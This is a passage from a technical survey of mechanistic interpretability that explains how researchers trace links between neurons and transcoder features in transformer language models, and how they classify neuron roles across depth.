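The first link goes from Dallas to Texas. Both "Dallas" neurons also respond to other places in Texas, the one in layer 0 mainly to Houston and the one in layer 5 to a variety of places. So by layer 5, the model already represents Dallas as one of several places in the same state. The first "Texas" neuron appears in layer 6.

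The next link runs from the word "capital" in the question to neurons that prepare the model to name a capital. The "capital" group begins in layer 3 with a neuron for the English word, followed in layer 4 by one that responds to the word in several languages. The "say a capital" group starts in layer 17.

The model must then combine information about the state with the need to name a capital. The "Texas" neuron is in layer 21, so it can't activate the "say a capital" neurons in layers 17 and 21, though it could affect the two in layer 23. The two groups are therefore more likely to be separate branches that join later than consecutive steps in one chain. They could join at the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31. The two in layer 31 can only affect the output directly, because it is the last layer and there are no later neurons to activate.

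Arora and colleagues tested one group at a time by steering. They multiplied the group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and let the original model recompute everything after it. For every group except "state", they found a multiplier that changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. This result is consistent with the "Texas" group supplying the state and another branch making the answer a capital.

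They also steered neuron 8079 of layer 23, the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, on all 50 questions. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2, and on most questions this alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, reports the same change in a graph built from learned features, where suppressing the "capital" step on the Dallas prompt makes the model answer "Texas".

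Steering shows that these neurons affect the answer, but it measures their total effects. If the "Dallas" neurons activate the "Texas" neurons, suppressing the first group should also lower the second group's activations. The published steering results include the model's answers but not the next group's activations, so the evidence for individual links comes mainly from the scores. The results also don't show whether neuron 8079 mostly writes directly to the logits or mostly activates neurons in the eight layers after it.

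The choice of 23 neurons also relied on their descriptions, which can miss what a neuron does in a particular task. In a second study of the same model, Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 10,000 addition problems. Some scored high only when the sum ended in a certain digit. One of these neurons scored high for sums ending in 7, but its description mentions years and US presidents. *ADAG* (2026) replaced the manual selection by automatically grouping and describing all the neurons in a circuit.

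### Graphs built from learned features

The Anthropic study that inspired the Dallas experiment used different nodes. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a chain of neurons is hard to interpret. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) therefore replaced MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder is a much wider layer trained to produce the same output as the original while keeping few of its units active. Researchers call these units features, and each has one read direction, the encoder, and one write direction, the decoder.

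As with neurons, the link between two features at the same token is the first feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder with the second feature's encoder. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, keep the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat the search for each of those. They keep only the strongest paths after each round and merge them into one graph at the end.

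*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this to cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer feature reads the stream at one layer but contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This can make the traced chain much shorter than the model's. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 activates one in layer 6, which activates one in layer 7 that raises a logit. A single feature could read the stream at layer 5 and directly supply what the layer 7 neuron writes, so the graph would show one step where the model takes three.

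The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can't show which neurons activate which. It may also be wrong on other prompts. If something suppressed the layer 6 neuron, the chain in the model would break, but the feature would still write its output at layer 7. To find trigger neurons, researchers have to study the neurons themselves, or at least use transcoders that each write to only one layer.

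Transcoders also reproduce the model imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. For a single prompt, they therefore add the difference between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs to the transcoder's output at every layer and token. They also hold attention weights and normalization divisors constant. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the attribution graph maps its links.

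The added differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing links but no incoming ones. If much of a feature's input comes from an error node, the chain stops there, and the graph doesn't show which earlier components were responsible. The amount of computation hidden this way varies. In the Pythia-70M study, removing the errors of SAEs on the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those for MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

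A graph of neurons needs no error nodes, because the contributions of a layer's neurons add up exactly to the layer's output. Pruning still removes most neurons, but the researcher can lower the threshold to see them. A local replacement model can match the original model's output on one prompt without using the same mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues also changed features and found that later features mostly responded as the graph predicted.

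Size is a problem for both kinds of graph. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Computing the links is less of a problem. For graphs of transcoder features, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that this takes from a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. People often have to do the final interpretation, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where experts derived the circuits from the pruned graphs.

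The two kinds of graph can share many nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. In the last third of the layers, such features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder. In early layers, they made up at most a third. The two kinds of graph are therefore likely to share more neurons at the end of a chain than at the start.

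Features that matched no neuron varied more between training runs, so a chain that passes through them may depend on which transcoder the researcher trained. But these features aren't all artefacts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. However, keeping only the most active neurons and adding a small trained correction to each layer's output preserved the model's predictions better than using transcoders did, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

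Any such graph also depends on the target it is traced from. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced graphs in Gemma-2-2B both from the next token's logit and from a probe, a direction in the residual stream that indicates whether a text is toxic. Ablating the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Ablating those found only in the logit's graph changed the next token on every prompt but lowered the toxicity score by 0.7. A chain traced from a logit can therefore miss neurons that detect something in the text if the next token doesn't depend on it.

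### What frozen attention leaves out

Neuron graphs and feature graphs both treat attention weights as constants, so, like the copying formula, they miss a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. If a neuron's only effect is to make a later head attend to "Dallas", it has no link to that head's output and its score is zero, even though ablating it could change the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the letters D, A and G, but the word "National" has hardly any influence. They think its main contribution may be to direct attention to the right words, which the graph can't show.

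Freezing the divisors hides further effects, such as how entropy neurons rescale logits. The neurons that cause attention sinks affect both the divisors and the attention weights, so their scores can also be far too low.

Ablation and steering do capture these effects, so a neuron with a low score but a large total effect is a good candidate for a trigger that works through attention or normalization. But to find such neurons, a researcher would have to ablate some that were already dropped from the graph.

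## Which neurons are connected, and how few inputs a neuron needs

Each graph in the previous section describes a single prompt. The weights are the same on every prompt, so an analyst can also examine which neurons can affect each other before choosing any text. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, with 3,072 neurons per layer, which makes about 623 million possible links between neurons. Scoring them all takes seconds on one graphics card, but finding out which ones matter on real text is harder.

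### The coupling coefficient

Wang scored every possible connection in GPT-2 small and six other models, including those to and from attention heads. If W is the matrix through which a component writes to the stream and R is the matrix through which a later component reads from it, their coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later component receives nothing that the earlier one writes, and it can't exceed 1. Elhage and colleagues had used the same score for pairs of attention heads.

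For two neurons, W is the single column w_A, R is the single row r_B, and their product is one number. The coefficient is then

C = |w_A·r_B| / (|w_A| × |r_B|)

which is the absolute cosine of the angle between A's write direction and B's read direction.

The cosine leaves out A's activation, the lengths of the two vectors and the sign of their dot product, all of which are in the link formula. For example, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 have a dot product of 0.5, while vectors of lengths 3 and 2 with a cosine of 0.1 have a dot product of 0.6. At equal activations, the second pair has the stronger link. A link with a high cosine can also be inhibitory.

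To judge whether a cosine is high, we need to know how large it typically is between unrelated directions. If we choose the axes so that B's read direction is the first axis, and scale A's write direction to length 1, the cosine is the first of the write direction's d coordinates. The squares of these coordinates add up to 1, and in a random direction they all have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, a typical cosine between unrelated directions is therefore about 0.036. Wang proves that the average of C² is also 1/d for heads, whatever their matrices.

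### Neuron wires

High cosines are far more common in GPT-2 small than chance predicts:

| Absolute cosine | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.15 | about 18,000 | 511,605 |
| at least 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| at least 0.30 | practically none | 26,100 |
| at least 0.50 | practically none | 2,066 |

The highest cosine is 0.89, but only about one pair in 4,400 reaches 0.2, and the great majority follow the chance distribution closely. On average, each neuron in layers 1 to 11 has about four inputs with a cosine above 0.2.

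Wang calls the pairs above 0.5 "wires". All seven models have some, but the number varies even between models of the same shape. GPT-2 small has 2,066, Pythia-160m has 725 and GPT-Neo-125M has 376, although all three have the same number of candidate pairs. Pythia-6.9B has only 1,837 among 133 billion candidate pairs, but a fixed threshold is stricter in a wider model. Its stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.5 is about 32 times the chance level, compared with 14 times in GPT-2 small. All seven models have plain neurons, so the count doesn't cover gated neurons, which would need a cosine for each of their two read directions.

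On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons in GPT-2 small have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This doesn't prove that the first neuron activates the second. If the first adds more of something already in the stream, and the second responds to that same thing, the two will be active together even when the first's contribution to the second is negligible. Distinguishing these cases requires removing the first neuron's contribution and measuring the second, which Wang did not do for neuron pairs.

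### Ablations guided by the map

Wang's main ablation test was on attention heads. Wang linked heads with unusually strong couplings into a graph, which a standard clustering algorithm divided into five communities in GPT-2 small. One community of 30 heads contains the five strongest induction heads. Wang ran the model on 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the loss was in the copy. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of that difference, while doing the same to random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. Wang tested only this community, and in GPT-Neo-125M the random groups did almost as much damage.

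In a smaller experiment, Wang ranked all neurons by their coupling into the queries, keys and values of the five induction heads, then fixed the highest-ranking ones at their average activations. In GPT-2 small, fixing the top 100 made almost no difference, but fixing the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the advantage from copying, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia-160m, fixing the top 1,000 removed 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random neurons. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42, compared with 0.09 for the random neurons, so some of the damage was not specific to copying.

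The weights can therefore be used to find neurons that matter to chosen later components, but the effect was spread over hundreds of neurons. Induction is also a poor test case for neurons, because four of the five induction heads were among the three heads in their layer most weakly coupled to earlier neurons. Wang suggests that recalling facts, which depends more on MLP layers, would be a better test.

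### Why a weight is only a possible link

A large dot product between two neurons has no effect if the first is inactive whenever the second could respond. For instance, a neuron that detects Chinese text and one that detects French text might be strongly connected yet never active on the same token.

Some such connections are unavoidable. A model can store more features than its stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the model needs three independent features, each written and read along its own direction. The best arrangement spaces the directions 120 degrees apart, which gives every pair a dot product of −0.5. Each feature then lowers the input of the other two by 0.5 per unit of activation, even if the three are unrelated. This does little harm if the features rarely occur together, or if a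 threshold filters out the unwanted input.

Interference weights are connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They make it hard to read chains from the weights, because the size of a weight doesn't indicate whether the model uses the connection or whether it is an unwanted side effect.

### Telling useful weights from interference

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic measured interference in a model small enough for exhaustive tests. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalization, so one component's direct effect on another's input depends only on the weights and the first component's activation. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and added back the transcoder's error.

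They then calculated the "virtual weights" between tokens, positions, features and logits. A virtual weight is the product of all the weights between two units. For example, the virtual weight from a feature to a token's logit is the dot product of the feature's write direction with the token's unembedding vector. The model had 2.9 million parameters, and writing out all these products gave 331 million virtual weights.

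Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. For a weight v that connects a unit with activation s to the logit of a token with probability p, the effectiveness is

½ × v² × the average of s² × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the token has almost no chance of being chosen. If s is 1, a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0008. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 130 times as much.

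The other score, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse. Helpfulness tests for interference more directly, but it takes a lot of computation for weights that don't lead straight to a logit. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so finding even the sign of the average requires a lot of text.

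For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest weight from "IN" to any logit raises "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" out of the top ranks and "E" up to second place.

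In other cases the largest weights were the useful ones. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the byte tokens that begin Chinese characters.

A third example is closer to the question of trigger neurons because it concerns what activates a feature. One feature was strongly active only on line breaks in code, but its largest positive input weights came from position embeddings. These weights were misleading because the positions affected the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant input. The weights that mattered most were negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which looking only for the strongest positive connections would miss. Attention supplied positive input on all whitespace in passages of code, and the negative weights kept the feature off everywhere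 except at line breaks.

Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness separated them better than size did. Moderately effective weights included both kinds, but the most effective were all helpful, and were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so a better way of ranking them would not have produced a much sparser model. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For instance, if the model treats all word endings alike, one connection from a "word ending" unit could replace thousands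 of connections from separate tokens.

A single-layer model has no chains from one MLP neuron to another, so these proportions may not apply to links between MLP neurons. The problem also occurs in larger models. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They used statistics on which features were active together to scale down the weights between unrelated ones. Turner and colleagues think such statistics may still be useful in large models, because effectiveness and helpfulness are hard to compute there.

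### Ranking the inputs a neuron receives

Even a clean list of strong connections wouldn't show what determines a neuron's activation, because weak contributions can add up. Suppose 500 earlier neurons are active, and each adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. If a later neuron's read direction also has length 1, each vector raises or lowers that neuron's input by about 0.036. Together they typically change it by about 0.8, while a single connection with a cosine of 0.5 would change it by 0.5.

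Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested how many of these contributions a neuron needs. They studied four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with gated neurons. For every MLP neuron, they split the input into contributions from earlier MLP neurons, attention outputs, embeddings and biases. Their attention units are the same as Yu and Ananiadou's attention neurons.

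They ranked each earlier neuron s by how much its contribution to the target neuron B varies over ordinary text:

relevance = (w_s·r_B)² × variance of (a_s / σ)

As before, a_s is the activation and σ is the normalization divisor. Variance is a sensible choice because a neuron that contributes the same amount on every token acts like a constant bias and can't explain why B is active on some tokens and not others. The ranking therefore depends on variation as well as alignment. An earlier neuron with a dot product of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a score of 0.01, while one with a dot product of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2 gets 0.04.

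The ranking for each target neuron is the same on every prompt, unlike the inner-product ranking of query neurons. This makes it practical to rank the inputs of every neuron in a model, but the ranking can miss rare triggers. Suppose an earlier neuron has an activation of 5 on one token in 10,000 and is otherwise inactive. Its variance is only 0.0025, a sixteenth of the variance of a neuron that constantly fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.2. But the first neuron may be the main reason the target responds on the token where it is active. A neuron involved in recalling a single obscure fact could well have this pattern.

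### How few inputs are enough

To test the rankings, Knittel and Pfister kept a neuron's highest-ranking inputs and replaced each of the others with its average. They always kept the embeddings, and they used the normalization divisor from the original run. They estimated the averages and variances on one set of texts and ran the tests on another.

They then measured the correlation between the neuron's input under this mask and its original input. They also tested how well the masked input predicted whether the neuron's original activation was above 0.5. They scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a token on which the neuron is active gets a higher masked input than one on which it isn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

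With 10% of the inputs, both measures were high in all the models. With 5%, the AUROC was still above 0.9 in most layers. First-layer neurons did almost as well with 1%, because their input comes mostly from the embeddings. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the middle layers did worse than the early and late ones. The test on that model covered only the input to the gate, not the other factor.

A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has more than 40,000 earlier neurons and attention neurons as possible inputs, so even 5% of them is over 2,000. Fewer matter on any given token, because most are inactive. Knittel and Pfister point out that if a target neuron depends on 10% of its possible inputs and 5% of those are active on a token, only 0.5% contribute much. They checked this in the middle layer of each model by also replacing all but the most active 5% of earlier activations with their average inactive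 values, and the results hardly changed.

The weights alone were a good guide to which inputs to keep. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, large and XL, ranking inputs by the size of the dot product worked nearly as well as using the full score. For GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ranking had to include the variances as well. Ranking by variance alone was clearly worse everywhere, and keeping a random 25% of inputs gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86.

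Even so, Wang's census found far too few pairs with unusually high cosines to explain these results. In GPT-2 small, a neuron has on average about four earlier neurons with a cosine above 0.2, whereas the masks for the last layer keep over 2,000 inputs. If the directions were random, 5% of pairs would have an absolute cosine above about 0.07. Many of the inputs that the masks keep are therefore probably no better aligned with the target neuron than expected by chance. They still change its activation, because the model adds up every contribution, whether or not training shaped that connection.

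Chance also accounts for some of the apparent sparsity. If a neuron had many independent inputs with equally variable activations and random write directions, the 5% with the largest dot products would supply about 28% of the variation in its input, and the top 10% about 44%. Repeating the test on a model with random weights could show how much sparsity training adds, but Knittel and Pfister compared ways of choosing inputs only in trained models.

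The inputs they kept also may not be the ones a neuron depends on most. If two earlier neurons always rise and fall together, keeping either one may be enough to predict the target, even though both contribute to it. Knittel and Pfister therefore describe their percentages as upper bounds on how many inputs a neuron needs, and their results as evidence that the chosen inputs are sufficient, not necessary.

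### Masking every layer at once

The tests above masked one neuron at a time and did not pass its altered activation on to later layers. Knittel and Pfister then masked the inputs of every MLP neuron in the model together, so that errors in early layers carried into later ones. Attention heads and the final logits still received everything in the residual stream. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

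At moderate sparsity, perplexity hardly changed. Masking a random 25% of the inputs, by contrast, already did noticeable damage. The researchers also tried keeping the components with the most variable activations for every target neuron alike, which amounts to pruning the rest. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron worked better, but this advantage shrank once the masks became too strict:

| Model | Share of inputs kept when the advantage began to shrink |
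|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2 large and XL | around 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | between 25% and 15% |

The larger GPT-2 models have more inputs per neuron and needed a larger share of them. For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, 15% of the inputs is more than 50,000. This doesn't necessarily mean that its neurons are individually less selective, because errors can also accumulate over the model's 48 layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers masked the inputs to both factors of each gated neuron, so every neuron had two sources of error. The largest model they tested has 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity is also an average, so it could hide the loss of a rarely used ability.

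### Training for sparse connections

Researchers can train a sparsely connected replacement for a model instead of looking for sparse connections in the finished model. Turner and colleagues describe one such method, sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders, as targeting interference directly. Each feature in an ordinary transcoder can receive small contributions from thousands of others. In the sparsely connected version, researchers also train a mask that sets most of the virtual weights between features to zero, so each feature depends on a small, fixed set of earlier ones.

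These masks, like Knittel and Pfister's, give each target one set of inputs for all prompts. But Knittel and Pfister worked with existing neurons, whereas a transcoder's features can adapt to the mask, so they may need far fewer connections. In early experiments on the six-layer Pythia-70M, one version had a median of about 100 inputs per feature, and the connections often made sense to a human reader. However, many features never became active and the reconstruction was poor even without the mask, so these experiments don't establish how well the method works. The transcoders also used the original model's attention patterns, so the sparse connections don't explain where heads attend.

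The freedom to adjust the features also has a drawback. Training rewards a replacement for accurate outputs and few connections, which it might achieve with connections that the original model doesn't use. Turner and colleagues cite a warning from Drori, who found in related work on transformers trained with mostly zero weights that small, readable circuits could misrepresent how the model computes its answers. One could test a connection in a sparse transcoder by suppressing the earlier feature's direction in the original model and checking whether the later feature responds as the mask implies.

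## How triggering and writing are distributed across depth

The weights show which neurons can affect each other, but not how many matter mainly by affecting others. Finding that out requires measuring both each neuron's direct effect on the output and its effect on later neurons. Earlier attempts to sort neurons by role were often based only on the tokens each neuron writes.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

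*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. The study correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across the models over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of the neurons were "universal", meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation, and their weights suggested that they play a few recurring roles.

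Prediction neurons raise the logits of a particular set of tokens, such as those for years, while suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. Summarizing earlier findings, Gerstner and Schütze write that suppression neurons tend to be active when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. A neuron that suppresses years might be active after "in", where a year could follow but often doesn't.

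Prediction and suppression neurons are both writers. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that switch off attention heads, which makes them triggers, and the entropy neurons described earlier, which change the entropy of the prediction.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions. Doing the same to non-universal neurons had little effect. Universal neurons in early layers seemed especially important. The experiment measured total effects, so it doesn't show whether the early neurons wrote directly to the logits or activated something else.

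### A census of every neuron

Oh and colleagues measured both routes for every neuron in three 405-million-parameter models, which they trained on educational web text with different random seeds. Each model has 24 layers of 4,096 plain GELU neurons, or 98,304 in all. For each neuron, they searched 10 million tokens of text and collected some of the contexts in which it was most active. They then calculated its direct effect on the next-token logits in those contexts (its "push") and its expected effect on the inputs of later neurons.

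They expressed the push as a share of the gap between the two highest logits. If those logits are 12 and 10, the gap is 2, and a push of 0.6 is 30% of it. They counted a push below 10% of the gap as negligible and one above 100% as decisive, because a push that large could swap the top two tokens. The main cutoff was 25%.

| Group | Share of neurons | Defining property |
|---|---|---|
| Stream couples | 71–72% | Later neurons respond, but the logits hardly move |
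| Nudges | about 10% | The logits move, but by less than the cut |
| Logit couples | about 8% | The logits move by more than the cut |
| Subject-fixed | 7–8% | Tied to numbers, dates, citations or non-Latin text, whatever the push |
| Unclassified | about 3% | Ambiguous or unreadable descriptions |

The shares were nearly the same in all three models. Five in six logit couples were in the last quarter of the layers, so about 27% of the neurons in the last six layers were logit couples, compared with fewer than 2% in the first 18. Even near the output, most neurons did not individually move the logits by more than the cutoff.

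The logit lens gives a list of tokens for any neuron, but by this count the list describes a sizeable effect for only about one neuron in twelve. About a seventh of the logit couples mainly suppressed tokens.

### How much depends on the cut

With the cut at 25% of the gap, 10.6% of neurons exceeded it. This is more than the share of logit couples, presumably because some subject-fixed neurons also have large pushes. Lowering the cut to 20% raised the share to 16.8%, and raising it to 30% lowered the share to 7.0%, so one in twelve doesn't mark a natural boundary between two kinds of neuron. But at least 83% of neurons fell below the cut in all three cases.

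Measuring a neuron's push where it is most active overstates how common writers are on ordinary text. Of the neurons whose push exceeded the threshold there, only 31% still exceeded it at the 99th percentile of their activations, and only 1% at the median.

However, measuring one neuron at a time can miss the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose 5,000 active neurons each change the gap between two logits by 2% of its size, in random directions. Each change is negligible by the census's standard, but together they would typically change the gap by 1.4 times its size. A model could therefore get much of its answer directly from neurons that the census doesn't count as writers.

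The researchers calculated the pushes and their size classes from measurements, but one language model described each neuron in words and another assigned it to one of 24 classes within the four groups. When a third model classified 1,000 neurons from each run again, it chose the same group 92% of the time and the same class 76% of the time, so the broad groups are more reliable than the classes. The largest class, with almost 29% of all neurons, is called "opaque-trigger stream writer" because the models apparently found no clear pattern in what activates, or triggers, these neurons.

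Not all the stream couples are proven triggers. Almost any write changes the inputs of many later neurons at least slightly. In these models, a neuron's effect was spread over about 1,800 of the 4,096 neurons in the next layer, for both stream couples and logit couples. Stream couples stand out because their direct effect is small, not because they have stronger links. A stream couple with a large effect on the output must act through later components or normalization, but some may have no large effect. Telling these cases apart would require ablating each stream couple and measuring its total effect, which the researchers did not do.

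### How far a contribution carries

The census predicted each neuron's effect on later neurons from the residual stream alone, as the link formula does. This leaves out the responses of the layers in between. To find out how much difference they make, Oh and colleagues ran the following check on every neuron in all three models:

1. Scale the neuron's activation to 1.5 times its original value at the token where it is active, and let the model recompute everything that follows.
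2. Do the same with half the original value.
3. Subtract the second set of later neurons' inputs from the first.

The activation differs between the two runs by exactly its original value, so the result is directly comparable to the predicted contribution. The response was close to linear, and smaller steps gave the same results.

In the next layer, the pattern of changes across neurons matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.99. In later layers, the changes still pointed in the predicted direction but became smaller. About 60% of the predicted effect remained four layers later, and about 20% twelve layers later. The figures were almost identical in the three models and for every group of neurons.

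The vector a neuron adds stays in the residual stream, so the decline must come from how later layers respond to it, for instance by adding a vector that partly cancels it. The researchers did not identify which layers were responsible.

This affects how to interpret scores based on dot products. Wang's cosines and Yu and Ananiadou's query scores treat a link across twelve layers the same as a link to the next layer. But if the link formula gives a contribution of 1.0 between two neurons twelve layers apart, the net change in the second neuron's input would be only about 0.2 in these models. The 1.0 may be correct for the direct link, but other routes between the two neurons cancel most of it. The 0.2 is an average over a whole layer, so individual links may weaken more or less.

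The check also measured inputs, not activations, so it shows that contributions reach later neurons, but not how often they switch those neurons on.

### Writing against the read direction

Oh and colleagues also compared each neuron's write direction with its own read direction. They call a neuron opposed if the two point in roughly opposite directions, so that it removes some of what it responds to, and amplifying if it adds to what it responds to. They defined the read direction as the direction in the stream that raises the neuron's activation most, averaged over many tokens, which accounts for the activation function and normalization.

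In the three models, 83% of neurons were opposed, up from half at the start of training. In the core, the researchers' name for the 16 neurons per layer with the strongest relation between the two directions, 98.5% were opposed.

An opposed neuron tends to inhibit later neurons with the same read direction. Suppose the stream has a component of 3 along that direction, and the opposed neuron responds by writing −1 along it. A later neuron with the same read direction then gets an input of 2 instead of 3. The opposed neuron doesn't switch itself off, because it reads the stream only once at each token.

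To test whether it matters that neurons write along their own read directions, the researchers removed that part of each neuron's write direction. Doing this one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.004 to 0.59, while random changes of the same size raised it by at most 0.01. Most of the increase came from a single direction that the read directions of a layer share. The layer as a whole dampens the residual stream along this direction, and much of that damping remains even when the write directions are shuffled among the neurons. Removing the parts specific to individual neurons raised the loss much less.

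### Opposed neurons can raise the right answer

A neuron can be called "negative" because it is opposed or because it lowers the correct token's logit, but these are different properties. The first depends on the dot product of w with r, and the second on the dot product of w with the token's unembedding vector u. For example, if r is (1, 0), w is (−0.5, 0.3) and u is (0.2, 1), then w·r is −0.5, so the neuron is opposed, but w·u is +0.2, so a positive activation raises the token's logit. The neuron's indirect effect can also have either sign.

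Oh and colleagues measured the total effects of the core neurons in one of their models and in OLMo-1B, an open model with 16 layers of gated neurons. They removed one neuron at a time, let the later layers respond, and recorded the change in the actual next token's logit relative to the average of all logits. The table covers the core neurons that were opposed:

| Effect of the neuron | 405M model (381 neurons) | OLMo-1B (243 neurons) |
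|---|---|---|
| Raises the next token's logit on average | 167 (44%) | 177 (73%) |
| Raises it reliably | 40 (10%) | 85 (35%) |
| Lowers it reliably | 68 (18%) | 15 (6%) |
| Shortens the residual stream on average | 373 (98%) | 162 (67%) |

In OLMo, most opposed neurons raised the correct token's logit on average, but only about a third did so reliably, meaning that the 95% interval for the average effect excluded zero. In the smaller model, more of them reliably lowered the logit than reliably raised it. For more than half the neurons in each model, the interval included zero, so the sign of the average effect is uncertain.

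The test used only 16 passages of 256 tokens, and the researchers did not correct for testing hundreds of neurons. If no neuron had any effect, about 2.5% would still appear to raise the logit reliably, and another 2.5% would appear to lower it. For OLMo, that is about six neurons in each direction, so some of the 15 that seemed to lower the logit may be false positives. The 85 that raised it are far too many to be due to chance alone.

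Another experiment shows that a neuron's token list can be misleading. By the logit lens, the core neurons of the 405M models promote more common tokens than random neurons do, so reversing their write directions should make common tokens less likely. But when the researchers reversed the 16 most strongly opposed neurons in every layer, the output shifted towards common tokens and the loss rose by 0.20 more per token, compared with reversing equally active neurons with write directions of similar length. The lens doesn't account for the size and sign of each activation or for how later layers respond to the reversed writes, and either could explain why the shift went the opposite way.

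### Strengthening and weakening in gated models

Gerstner and Schütze had earlier compared read and write directions in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. They measured the cosine between a neuron's write direction and r_in, the read direction of the factor that the gate multiplies. They called neurons with a cosine above 0.5 enrichment neurons and those with a cosine below −0.5 depletion neurons. They called either type "conditional" if the neuron's gate responds to something unrelated. For instance, a conditional depletion neuron might remove the prediction of a particular word, but only where the model predicts a verb.

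In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons help build up information about a concept before the model recalls facts about it. They allow for a loose match between the two directions, so a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin could also count as an enrichment neuron. They think depletion neurons may help narrow the prediction later. Gerstner and Schütze relate these roles to two of the stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which divides a model's layers by function.

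In a follow-up, *Weakening neurons* (2026), Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues sort gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones, and in their subtitle they attribute "outsize influence" to the weakening neurons. According to Oh and colleagues, the study compares the cosine between each neuron's read and write directions with the cosines of mismatched pairs. This is a useful baseline because neurons in a layer may share a common direction, which would give even mismatched pairs cosines away from zero.

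Gerstner and Schütze found mostly positive cosines in early layers, while Oh and colleagues found mostly opposed neurons there. The difference comes from how opposition is measured. In the first layer of OLMo-1B, which both groups studied, only about one neuron in 200 is opposed when judged by the weights alone, but about 199 in 200 are opposed when judged by the average response over real text.

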